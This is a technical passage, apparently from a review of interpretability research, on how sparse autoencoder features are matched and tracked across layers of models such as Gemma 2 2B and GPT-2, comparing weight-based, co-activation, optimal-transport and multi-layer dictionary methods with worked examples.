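Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and therefore 325 pairs of layers, but the feature matchings for the 25 adjacent pairs can be composed to produce all the others.

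Errors accumulate along a chain of matches. If each link is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five links is entirely right 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time, and a chain of ten only 35%. Once a chain goes wrong, it has almost no chance of returning to the right feature among 16,384. Real errors may not be independent. If the same tenth of features fails at every step, 90% of five-link chains are entirely right, but if a different tenth fails at each step, only 50% are. One-to-one pairing also prevents isolated mistakes, because matching a feature to the wrong partner displaces the feature that partner belonged to.

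Direct matching of distant layers avoids this accumulation but can miss features whose directions drift. In the toy network from the first section, the city feature's direction turns by 90 degrees over two layers, so direct matching would miss it, but a chain could follow it one step at a time. Which method works better therefore depends on whether bad links or gradual drift causes more errors in a real model.

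### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match on public SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Each experiment followed 100 features across 16 layers, for about 1,600 comparisons. GPT-4o mini compared the descriptions of the two features in each matched pair and labeled them SAME (3 points), MAYBE (2) or DIFFERENT (1).

Matched features with a small squared error generally had similar descriptions. Between layers 19 and 20, for example, a feature for sports players' statistics was matched to another for players' statistics, and a feature for people's names was matched to one for names and references to individuals. Pairs with a large error often had nothing in common. Between the same two layers, a feature described as covering grammatical structures was matched to one for historical events and timelines.

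There were almost no SAME verdicts in the first layers. The number began to rise after layer 10.

To measure persistence over longer distances, the researchers matched layers 10, 12 and 20 with every later layer, both directly and by composing the matches between adjacent layers. The average score declined gradually and remained meaningfully high for about five layers. Composed matches worked adequately over short distances, especially late in the network, but did worse than direct matches over longer ones. Matches starting from layer 20 can't show persistence beyond five layers, because the last SAE is at layer 25.

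The figure of about five layers comes from comparing descriptions of features, and the grading was generous. GPT-4o mini was told to give the top score only to descriptions about the same things, but the example pair was a feature for words about labelling and classifying data and a feature for labels and identifiers in structured formats. Two features with the same broad topic could therefore count as SAME. An average score of 2 is also ambiguous, because every pair could be a MAYBE, or half could be SAME and half DIFFERENT.

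Features can have the same description but behave differently. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* found more than 150 features mentioning coffee across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1. Three of them, at different layers, had exactly the same description, "references to coffee", but responded differently to a text about coffee.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026) reran SAE Match as a baseline for their own method in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They compared decoder vectors and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, describe the features and judge 100 pairs per setting. The table gives the share of pairs judged similar.

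| SAEs | Layers | Matched directly | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 6 | 55.6% | – |
| | 5 and 11 | 22.2% | 6.8% |
| | 0 and 11 | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP outputs | 12 and 13 | 17.2% | – |
| | 12 and 25 | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| | 0 and 25 | 8.0% | 5.2% |

Direct matching did better in three of the four long-distance tests. The exception, layers 12 and 25 of Gemma, amounts to about five pairs in a hundred, so it may be chance. (The published error bars of one to three points reflect repeated judgements of the same pairs, not the choice of pairs.)

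The low figure for neighbouring Gemma layers doesn't contradict the original results, because these SAEs reconstruct the outputs of single MLP blocks. The residual stream at one layer is part of the stream at the next, but MLP outputs don't accumulate this way, so there is much less reason to expect the same features in neighbouring blocks. Cao and colleagues also object to the method, arguing that decoder vectors trained on different distributions are only comparable when the layers are close together. The steep fall in GPT-2 from neighbouring to distant layers is consistent with this objection, but also with features that really do change between layers.

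### Skipping a layer

Balagansky and colleagues also tested their matches without using descriptions. They encoded the residual stream at layer *t*, renumbered the active features to their partners at layer *t* + 1, and rebuilt the stream with that layer's decoder:

$$\hat{x}^{(t+1)} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t+1)} P^{(t \to t+1)} f^{(t)}\!\left(x^{(t)}\right) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t+1)}$$

The model then continued from the rebuilt vector, skipping the computation between the two. If features pass through that computation unchanged and the pairing is right, the model should perform almost as well. The tests used 100 samples each of web text, code and Wikipedia articles. They measured how much the model's prediction loss rose, and how much of the variation in the true vectors the rebuilt ones captured (the explained variance). From layer 10 onwards, skipping a layer had little effect on quality,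 except for a drop at the last layer on code.

However, SAE Match did no better than a simpler shortcut without matching, which rebuilds the stream with layer *t*'s own decoder and passes the result on as if it came from layer *t* + 1. The two methods performed about equally well in the later layers, but SAE Match did worse in the earlier ones. In a separate experiment on layers 20 and 21, matching raised the loss more than the shortcut did.

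This makes the layer-skipping test weak evidence for the pairing. The stream changes only modestly at each step, so the vector from layer *t* is a fair substitute for the one from layer *t* + 1. Any pairing whose partners have nearly the same direction will produce nearly the same vector. The test does make it unlikely that SAE Match badly mismatches the strongest features in late layers, since wrong partners would add the wrong vectors. It can't show that matched features respond to the same things at both layers, because it never runs the second layer's encoder.

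In a variation that tests the matches more specifically, the researchers moved only the features with small matching errors to the new decoder and left the rest on the old one. Explained variance was generally higher when they swapped only lower-error pairs, which suggests that the error separates better matches from worse ones.

Prediction loss can also be very insensitive to match quality. Cao and colleagues compared four methods of matching features in Gemma's layer 12 with features in layer 13. The share of matched pairs that were similar ranged from 17% to 59% across the methods, but when they replaced the layer 12 features with their matches, the model's loss ranged only from 2.7477 to 2.7480. This replacement alters the output of one MLP block and leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, so it disturbs the model less than skipping a layer.

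### How many features should be active

Match quality also depends on sparsity, usually measured by L0, the average number of features active on a token. Balagansky and colleagues matched layers 20 and 21 using SAEs at five levels of sparsity. Explained variance was highest at an L0 of about 70. They suggest that sparser SAEs capture too little of the stream, and that with more than 100 active features, it becomes harder to match them all, and bad matches push the rebuilt vector in the wrong direction. The rise in prediction loss, however, kept shrinking as more features became active.

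The best L0 for matching isn't necessarily the best for finding the right features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. When they allowed too few active features, the SAEs blended features that tend to occur together. In one test, the data had an average of two active features, and one feature was correlated with four others. Lowering the SAE's L0 from 2 to 1.8 mixed part of that feature into all four. This happens because, with too few active features, a dictionary of blends reconstructs the training data better than a correct one.

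On Gemma 2 2B, their SAEs worked best for simple classifiers at an L0 of about 200. Those SAEs had twice as many features as the ones in the matching experiments, so the L0 figures aren't directly comparable. But if an L0 of 70 is too low, SAE Match may be pairing blends of features. Neighbouring layers with similar correlations between features could produce similar blends, and the weights would match well even though neither SAE had isolated the underlying features.

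### Encoder or decoder weights

SAE Match can match features by their encoder weights, their decoder weights, or both. Between layers 19 and 20, using the decoder weights alone worked about as well as using both, measured by how often matched features were active together. Using the encoder weights alone worked poorly.

A likely reason is that an encoder row has to detect its feature without responding to overlapping ones, so it depends on which other features are in the dictionary and can change even if its own feature doesn't. Folding may also contribute, because when thresholds are above 1 it shrinks the encoder rows and lengthens the decoder vectors, so the decoder accounts for most of the combined error.

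Checking whether the encoder and decoder weights give the same match is still useful. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched the features of SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starting points, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. The average similarity was 0.72 for features that got the same partner both times and 0.33 for the rest. In the paper, a feature counts as shared only if its encoder and decoder similarities are both above 0.7.

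That cut-off is necessary because two pairings can contain the same bad match. As *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, agreement between them means only that the same partner was the best available under both sets of weights. In the worked example, a3 could be matched to b3 in both pairings with a similarity of 0.25.

### A second model

The replication on the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B is less extensive than the Gemma study. Balagansky and colleagues measured the loss and explained variance at each layer, as they had for Gemma, and traced the first four features in the layer-10 dictionary up to layer 28. This shows that the method runs on another family of models, but four examples are weak evidence of how long features typically persist in Llama. The layer-skipping measurements have the same weakness as in Gemma.

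### Why matching fails in the early layers

Balagansky and colleagues attribute the lack of SAME verdicts before layer 10 mainly to the SAEs, although early features could also be changing from layer to layer. The dictionaries they used for the first five layers had L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125, so L0 differed by more than a factor of two between some neighbouring layers. When they switched to SAEs with more even sparsity, explained variance improved considerably.

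This has a plausible mechanism. If sparsity affects which features an SAE blends, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, two SAEs with very different L0 values could learn different features even from identical activations. But the explanation doesn't fit the layers just before the improvement, where L0 was about as even as in the later layers where matching worked, rising only from 68 at layer 5 to 77 at layer 10. Also, the follow-up experiment measured explained variance, so it doesn't show that even sparsity would have produced more SAME verdicts.

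Cho and colleagues provide evidence that features undergo real change in the first layers. In SAEs of the same size and family for Gemma 2 2B, 82.8% of layer-0 features had no counterpart at layer 1 with a decoder cosine of at least 0.3. From layer 1 to layer 2 the figure was 51.9%, and in later layers it was below 5%. GPT-2 small had a similar drop, from 86.8% unmatched after layer 0 to 16.0% after layer 1. They link this to layer 0 mostly representing the identity of the current token, before attention has brought in much context.

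A threshold of 0.3 is low, which makes the large early figures more convincing and the small later ones less so. The best of 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream would have a cosine of about 0.08 with a given feature, so a feature below 0.3 has at most a faint counterpart, though one above it may still have changed a great deal. Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 main directions of neighbouring dictionaries, on a scale where 1 means they span the same space. The score was 0.23 between layers 0 and 1, 0.34 to 0.42 for the next four pairs of layers, and 0.51 on average after that.

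Real change therefore probably accounts for most of the failure in the first two steps, and uneven sparsity may add to it up to layer 5. Neither explains why there were still so few SAME verdicts between layers 5 and 10. One possibility is that features there keep part of their direction while their meaning shifts. Another is that the grading fails, because early features respond to several things and are hard to describe, as Balagansky and colleagues suggest. The rate at which matched features were active together was also low in the early layers, but it didn't fall to zero as the SAME verdicts nearly did. At least some of those pairs were probably better than their descriptions implied. (Studies also disagree about how well features persist in the late layers.)

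### What a complete pairing leaves out

A bijection pairs every feature with exactly one partner, so it can't represent four of the six fates in the first section. If a feature splits in two, only one half can be matched to the original, and if two features merge, only one of them can be matched to the result. In both cases, the leftover feature is matched to a different one. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one-to-one.

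New and lost features are harder to notice. Suppose a tenth of the features at layer 5 disappear and layer 6 adds an equal number of new ones. SAE Match will pair the lost features with the new ones, so the list of matches will have no gaps. The only sign of these changes will be large errors in a tenth of the pairs.

Finding those pairs requires a cut-off, which folding makes harder to choose. Two perpendicular features with thresholds of 1 have a squared distance of 2. Two features with thresholds of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance of 20, although they are a far better match. Typical errors also differ between pairs of layers because the weights have different scales, so one cut-off won't work for the whole network. Cosine similarity avoids both problems, but it ignores strength.

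With a cosine cut-off, the choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching may hardly affect the overall match rate. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 from different starting points, and counted a feature as matched if its cosine was at least 0.7. Of the features matched by either rule, 97.8% were matched by both. The group, two of whose members also co-wrote SAE Match, used nearest-neighbour matching for its main analysis because it requires much less computation.

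The worked example shows why this can happen. With a cut-off of 0.7, both rules count a1 and a2 as matched and a3 as unmatched, but they give a1 different partners. A match rate can therefore be reliable even when the individual pairs are not, which matters to anyone tracing a particular feature through the network. The rules may disagree more across depth, because SAEs for different layers should have more real splits and mergers than two SAEs for the same layer.

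Later work relaxes the one-to-one rule by building flow graphs from nearest neighbours or by using optimal transport, which can divide a feature among several partners. Neither change helps if the weights are misleading. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that both mismatches from the toy network can occur even when both SAEs reconstruct their inputs exactly. Two features can have identical directions but never be active together, or perpendicular directions but perfectly matching activity. The proof concerns SAEs for the same layer, whose dictionaries share one set of coordinates. Directions can also drift across layers, so decoder weights are an even less certain guide there to when a feature fires.

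## Matching sparse features by when they are active

A decoder direction can match well even if the SAE feature it belongs to never fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested a deliberately degraded SAE against 22 features known in advance and paired each one with its best match in the SAE's dictionary. In 17 of the 22 pairs, the SAE feature stayed at zero on all 500 samples that contained only the known feature it was paired with. One of those 17 pairs had a decoder cosine of 0.92.

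The alternative is to run text through the model, encode each layer's activations with that layer's SAE, and compare the features' activations token by token. This doesn't require the layers to share coordinates, because every layer processes the same tokens.

### Four measures of co-activation

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared features in neighbouring layers using four measures. One is the Pearson correlation that Li and colleagues used for neurons, which takes into account how strongly each feature fires. The other three only count tokens. If *U* is the set of tokens on which the earlier feature is active and *D* is the set for the later feature, then

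$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|U \cup D|}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|D|}$$

Sufficiency is how often the later feature fires when the earlier one does, and necessity is how often the earlier feature fires when the later one does.

Suppose the earlier feature is active on 100 tokens, the later one on 400, and both on 98. Sufficiency is 98/100 = 0.98, necessity is 98/400 = 0.245, and Jaccard similarity is 98/402 = 0.244. The later feature is active on almost every token where the earlier one is, and on 302 others. This suggests that a broader feature has absorbed the earlier one. The reverse pattern, with low sufficiency and high necessity, suggests that a general feature has become more specialised.

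Jaccard similarity doesn't show this asymmetry. Two features that each fire on 250 tokens and share 98 also have a Jaccard similarity of 0.244, but neither contains the other (sufficiency and necessity are both 0.39).

Correlation has the same limitation. For rare features that are either fully on or fully off, the correlation is about the square root of sufficiency times necessity, which is 0.49 in the first example.

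The three counting measures need a rule for when a feature is active. Maximum activations vary widely between features, so Balcells and colleagues count a feature as active when it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum. This threshold can greatly change the result. Suppose a later feature fires at full strength on the 100 tokens where the earlier feature is active, and at a tenth of full strength on 300 others. The Jaccard similarity is 1 with the 20% threshold, but would be 0.25 if every non-zero activation counted.

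### Turnover in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues applied these measures to the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, using residual-stream SAEs with 24,576 features each and 10 million tokens of text. They compared each feature with every feature in the next layer, more than six billion pairs in total. They counted a feature as passed through if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with one or more features in the next layer. By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers. They suggest that the model may build up features in early layers for later use and then drop them from the residual stream.

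A threshold of 0.95 is strict. For on-or-off features, it requires the product of sufficiency and necessity to be at least 0.90, so a feature counts as "disappeared" even if a later feature fires on all of its tokens and just 12% more. Many of the "disappeared" features may therefore have very similar features in the next layer.

The turnover depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 1, virtually no features pass through. A substantial number of features have more than ten partners in the next layer only when the threshold is 0.2 or lower. One of the researchers settled on about 0.95 by looking at pairs of features near a given correlation, judging whether their descriptions meant the same thing, and moving the threshold up or down accordingly.

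Those descriptions came from GPT-3.5 and were often inaccurate. It described one layer-0 feature as words related to padding or cushioning, but the feature fires on "pad" and "pads". Its correlation with a layer-1 feature for flat objects such as writing pads was 0.99. Conversely, two features in layers 4 and 5 had nearly identical descriptions about seriousness and urgency but a Jaccard similarity of only 0.49. The 0.95 threshold for calling two features the same is therefore a judgement call, and the turnover figures depend on it.

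Some features persist for several layers. Balcells and colleagues followed a panic feature from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 between neighbouring layers. As with chains of weight matches, small differences can accumulate along a chain of correlations. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations (after subtracting their means), and in the worst case the angles add up. The five angles in the panic chain total about 50 degrees, so the correlation between its two ends must be at least 0.64. Five correlations of 0.95 would total 91 degrees, so the two ends might not be positively correlated.

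### Combinations and specialisation

Sufficiency and necessity can also link one feature to several others. Balcells and colleagues looked for later features that had exactly two earlier partners with a necessity of at least 0.999. One layer-2 feature for Estonia had two partners in layer 1, one for Baltic countries and one for place names, especially those in Estonia. The researchers liken this to an AND gate, because both earlier features are active almost every time the later one is.

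Features with high sufficiency form combinations that resemble OR gates. For example, either of two layer-0 features almost always activates a layer-1 feature for the word "Life". One is for organisations with "Life" in their name, and the other is for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

These scores establish only half of each logical relationship. Suppose two earlier features fire together on 1,000 tokens, and the later feature fires on 50 of them and nowhere else. Both necessities are 1, but an AND gate would fire on all 1,000 tokens. Similarly, sufficiency can be high even if the later feature also fires on many tokens where neither earlier feature is active. The missing half is easy to check by counting how often the later feature follows the proposed combination.

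To find larger structures, Balcells and colleagues treated the features as a network and used algorithms that find groups of features with many connections to each other and few to the rest. Some groups were chains with one feature per layer. In others, a general feature was followed by narrower ones in later layers. For example, a layer-2 feature for "evidence" responded to court cases, economics and scientific data, while a layer-4 feature in the same group responded only to evidence in court. In another group, a layer-5 feature responded to "special" in several contexts, and a layer-7 feature responded to "Special" in the job titles of law enforcement officials.

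The method sometimes groups features that represent different things, such as the names "Allen" and "Adams". The examples of specialisation may also just reflect two SAEs dividing the same information differently, as discussed in the first section. Balcells and colleagues have no theory of how the network would produce the narrower feature.

### What happens to features that disappear

A feature may still be in the residual stream even if the next layer's SAE has no unit for it. It should then appear in the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to rebuild. Balcells and colleagues tested this for features whose necessity was below 0.4 with every feature in the next layer. They projected the next layer's error onto each missing feature's decoder direction from the earlier layer. If the SAE had left the feature out, this projection should increase when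 the feature is more active. They found no sign of this, and suggest that the features may have split or merged.

The test rules out less than it seems to, because it checks only the old direction. It would miss a feature whose direction has changed, like the city feature in the first section's toy network. If a layer-7 SAE had no city feature, all of the city information would be in its error, but none of it would lie along the layer-5 direction.

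The test also counts a feature as lost when a broader feature has absorbed it. In the worked example with 100 and 400 tokens, necessity is 0.245, so the earlier feature would count as missing if it had no better partner. But the broader feature could reconstruct most of the earlier feature's contribution, leaving little in the error. We would therefore expect a merger to give a negative result, even though the information may still be there.

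Balcells and colleagues also tested whether co-activation reflects the earlier feature's influence on the later one. For each measure and each pair of neighbouring layers, they sampled ten pairs of features from each of ten similarity ranges. They set the earlier feature to zero, kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place so that it wouldn't affect the result, and recorded the average change in the later feature. On all four measures, more similar pairs showed a larger change on average, but the relationship was weak, especially for Jaccard similarity.

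Removing features one at a time can underestimate their influence. If two earlier features are each enough to activate a later one, the later one stays active when either is removed, so neither appears to matter.

### Comparing contexts with optimal transport

Co-activation measures count a match only when two features fire on exactly the same token. If one feature fires most strongly on "Paris" and another on the word "is" just after it, their Jaccard similarity could be zero, even though both may represent the same city.

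Cao and colleagues, whose tests of SAE Match appeared in the previous section, developed a method that compares the contexts in which features fire, without requiring the tokens to overlap. Cao and colleagues represent each feature by the 500 token positions where it is most active. Each position gets a weight equal to its share of the feature's total activation over those positions:

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{a_i(t)}{\sum_{s} a_i(s)}$$

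Here $a_i(t)$ is the activation of feature *i* at position *t*. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by ten leaves the weights unchanged, so differences in scale between layers don't matter.

The next step is to place all the contexts in one reference space. To match features from layers 5 and 11, for example, the method represents every selected position by its activation vector at layer 11, including those chosen by a layer-5 feature. It then computes the Wasserstein distance between features, which is the least total cost of moving one feature's weights onto the other's:

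$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq} \lVert z_p - z_q \rVert, \qquad \sum_q \pi_{pq} = w_{i,p}, \quad \sum_p \pi_{pq} = w_{j,q}$$

where $z_p$ is the vector for context *p*, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount of weight moved from *p* to *q*. The two conditions ensure that all of feature *i*'s weight leaves its contexts and that each of feature *j*'s contexts receives the right amount.

In an illustrative example, the reference space has one dimension and each feature has two contexts. The candidates for matching feature *i* are features *j* and *k*.

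| Feature | Positions of its contexts | Activations | Weights | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *i* | 0 and 10 | 6 and 2 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 2.5 |
| *j* | 1 and 10 | 50 and 50 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 5.5 |
| *k* | 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 |

The way to turn *i* into *j* with the least movement is to move 0.5 of the weight from 0 to 1, move 0.25 from 0 to 10, and leave the remaining 0.25 at 10. The total weight times distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3. For turning *i* into *k*, the total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 3.5, so *j* is the better match. Comparing average positions would have matched *i* to *k*, even though *k* never fires near 10.

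The method matches each feature to the candidate with the smallest distance, so several features can share a partner. To save time, it first shortlists the 25 candidates with the closest average positions and computes the transport distance only for those. If the example had many more candidates, the shortlist could exclude *j*.

Cao and colleagues prove a condition for recovering the correct match. Let Δ be the gap between the true distances to the best and second-best candidates, and let ε be the largest error in any measured distance. The method picks the right candidate if

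$$\Delta > 2\varepsilon$$

Measurement error can make the best candidate seem at most ε further away than it is, and any other candidate at most ε closer. In the example, Δ is 0.5, so *j* still measures as the closest as long as every error is below 0.25. "Right" here means the match that perfect measurement of this distance would give. The proof doesn't establish that features matched by this distance mean the same thing.

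### Accuracy for near and distant layers

Cao and colleagues used the description test from the previous section to compare their method with SAE Match and with nearest-neighbour matching by decoder cosine. The table gives the share of pairs that the language model judged similar. Each row shows only the better of the weight-based results. The one-context column comes from a rerun in which each feature kept only its strongest context.

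| SAEs | Layers | Best weight-based method | One context | 500 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 6 | 66.2% | 51.8% | 68.2% |
| | 5 and 11 | 22.2% | 21.0% | 23.2% |
| | 0 and 11 | 12.4% | 19.2% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP outputs | 12 and 13 | 20.4% | 37.6% | 58.6% |
| | 12 and 25 | 11.2% | 23.4% | 33.6% |
| | 0 and 25 | 8.4% | 22.2% | 34.8% |

In GPT-2's residual stream, using contexts adds only one to five points. The gains are much larger for Gemma's MLP outputs, where matching with even one context per feature beats the best weight-based method at every distance. This fits the earlier point that MLP outputs from different layers are less likely to share directions than the residual stream is.

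Most of the improvement seems to come from the shared reference space rather than the transport calculation. When Cao and colleagues replaced each feature's contexts with their weighted average, accuracy fell slightly for neighbouring layers, from 68.2% to 66.4% in GPT-2 and from 58.6% to 55.2% in Gemma. But accuracy rose for some distant layers, such as from 33.6% to 39.6% for Gemma's layers 12 and 25.

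The test favours methods that use activity, because the language model writes its descriptions from the text that activates each feature most strongly, and the transport method uses much the same evidence to find matches. Two features with the same strongest contexts will tend to get similar descriptions, even if they differ on all their other contexts. For a feature that fires on 50,000 tokens, the top 500 are only 1% of the total.

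In a further test, ten volunteers compared proposed matches for features that respond to single-digit sums. A plot of such a feature's activity over all 100 sums shows whether it detects, for example, a first number of 5. The volunteers preferred the transport matches to those from the other methods. This makes the evidence less dependent on generated descriptions, but all the features came from one layer, and the plots still show only activity.

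### Grouping the features of a circuit

Researchers can also use a distance between features from any two layers to simplify a circuit. Circuits often contain hundreds of features, so researchers combine those with similar roles into groups called supernodes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, grouped features of Claude 3.5 Haiku into supernodes by hand. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin", the supernodes included "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then tested the groups by suppressing each one. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital". Replacing the "Texas" features with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

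Cao and colleagues automated the grouping of features. Because a circuit spans many layers, they represented each context by joining its activation vectors from all layers. They computed the distance between each pair of features and repeatedly merged the closest groups. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, they reduced 50 features to seven supernodes that resembled a public grouping made by hand. The groups suggest that the model links Dallas to Texas, activates features for government and US courts, and arrives at Austin.

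A further test used 200 circuits per setting. A language model described a supernode from three of its features, then tried to distinguish three other members from three features outside it. Guessing would be right about half the time. In 50-feature circuits from Gemma, the language model was right 60.5% of the time when features were grouped by transport, compared with 54.9% for the best weight-based grouping. In GPT-2, both methods scored about 69%. In 200-feature circuits, transport scored about two percentage points higher in both Gemma and GPT-2. The gains were modest, and many supernodes were evidently still hard to recognise from their members.

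Features in one supernode needn't be the same feature, and may not even have the same effect. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, often found features that responded to similar inputs but pushed the output in opposite directions. Grouping features by the contexts in which they are active could combine them. They therefore compare both which input tokens a neuron depends on and which outputs it promotes, and a pair must be similar in both to score highly. On a set of prompts about state capitals, at most 0.1% of the pairs within their groups had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% for standard clustering of the same data.

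They also argue that a neuron's strongest activations reveal too little about it when its activity depends on text further back. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the preceding eight tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features more simply, by their role and the word on which they peak. For example, a feature that consistently peaks on "Texas" goes into the "Texas" group.

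In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used only one short prompt to find each circuit. They took the five most active features on each token in Gemma 2 2B, linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9, and removed any that fire on more than 1% of general text. Suppressing the linked features for one country and strengthening those for another changed the model's answer as intended 96% of the time on questions about capitals, currencies and languages. The equivalent intervention on verb transformations worked only 48% of the time.

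High correlations within one prompt are weak evidence that two features are the same. If both fire only on the token "China" there, their correlation is exactly 1, even if one detects countries and the other detects capitalised words. The steering results show that each group as a whole affects the answer, but not that the individual links are correct.

### Data, rare features and shared causes

Matching features by activity requires enough text for them to fire together, whereas matching by weights requires only the two SAEs. In GPT-2's layers 4 and 5, Balcells and colleagues found that at least 96% of feature pairs were active together ten times or fewer in two million tokens, and the figure was still 86% with ten million. Most of those pairs are unrelated, but in a small sample, two rare features that really match would also seldom be active together.

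Using 100 million tokens instead of ten million changed the correlations by only 0.00019 on average. That average includes billions of pairs with correlations near zero, so it doesn't show that the estimates for rare features were stable. If a feature fires ten times and its partner fires on nine of them, the estimated sufficiency is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.98. For the transport method, Cao and colleagues excluded the rarest features by testing only those with at least 30 activations, in samples of 128,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 1.28 million for Gemma.

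Rarity also affects how to interpret a low score. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared two kinds of SAE trained on the same layer of Pythia-70M and called a feature new if its best Jaccard similarity was below 0.1. In one setting, 85% of features counted as new, but so did 97% of equally rare random firing patterns. Rare features have low Jaccard similarity by default, so a count of "new" features means little without such a random baseline.

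Recording when features are active takes extra computation, which isn't always worthwhile. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes and found that, for pairs of features with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine explained 87% of the variation in activation similarity. The paper used the cosine because it takes less computation. Balcells and colleagues also tried decoder cosine but dropped it after unpromising early results; they were comparing features from different layers, where directions can drift.

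Neither approach shows whether one feature influences another, because features that are active together may only share a cause. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested for influence in Pythia-160M in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They used activity to find cases where a feature in the stream and a feature in the next MLP's output jointly predicted a third feature in the stream after that MLP. When they removed the MLP feature, the third feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations in only 14.5% of the 262,735 cases.

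Matching by decoder cosine was more reliable but found far fewer of the strong effects. Where the MLP feature and the third feature had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70% of the cases passed the same test. But in 88% of all the cases that passed, neither of the first two features had a cosine that high with the third. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, this share was 54%. The third features in these cases aren't necessarily persistent features that weight matching missed, since many may be new features that the MLP helped to compute.

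Co-activation does put a limit on how similar two features' effects can be. Suvorikova and colleagues considered the simplified case in which the rest of the network responds linearly and in the same way to every input. For features in one layer, they proved that

$$\text{causal similarity} = \text{co-activation} \times \text{cosine between the effects}$$

where co-activation is a version of the correlation that doesn't subtract the means. A cosine can't exceed 1, so two features with a co-activation of 0.2 have a causal similarity of at most 0.2. High co-activation guarantees nothing, because the effects may still point in different directions. Under these assumptions, activity data can rule out a causal match but can't confirm one.

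## Learning one dictionary for several layers

The methods described so far train a separate dictionary for each layer and then match the features. Researchers can skip the matching by training one dictionary on several layers at once, so that feature 12 at layer 5 is also feature 12 at layer 6. They still have to define what counts as the same feature, but they do so in the dictionary's design, and each design uses a different definition.

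Lindsey and colleagues write that Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun were probably the first to learn one dictionary for several layers, in 2021. Yun and colleagues fitted a dictionary with a single direction for each feature to the residual stream at all layers of a transformer, using an iterative optimisation method instead of an autoencoder.

### One direction for all layers

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. A multi-layer SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on residual stream vectors from every layer. Each layer's vector is a separate training example, so one token in a 12-layer model gives 12 examples. In the main experiments, the SAE kept the 32 strongest features for each vector and set the rest to zero.

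On Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, these SAEs left 8% to 11% of the variance unexplained, about the same as separate SAEs. They left more unexplained on larger models (21% for Gemma 2 2B and 30% for Llama 3.2 3B). Training takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same text.

This design can't represent a feature as a single dictionary feature if its direction changes between layers. In the toy network from the first section, the city direction is (1, 0, 0) at layer 5, (0.6, 0.8, 0) at layer 6 and (0, 1, 0) at layer 7. A multi-layer SAE can represent all three directions with two features, one for each of the first two coordinates. Across the three layers, the first feature's activation falls from 1 to 0.6 to 0, while the second's rises from 0 to 0.8 to 1. It looks as if one feature has replaced another, although the network has a single city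 feature throughout.

To measure how long features stay active, Lawson and colleagues work out how each feature's activity on a token is distributed over the layers. If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of feature *j* on token *t* at layer *ℓ*, the share at that layer is

$$P(L = \ell \mid T = t, J = j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer, and it grows as the activity spreads out. Two ratios summarise the results:

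$$\text{pooled ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}, \qquad \text{within-token ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

The pooled ratio compares one feature's spread over all its tokens with the spread of all features together. The within-token ratio measures how much of a feature's spread is present on a single token.

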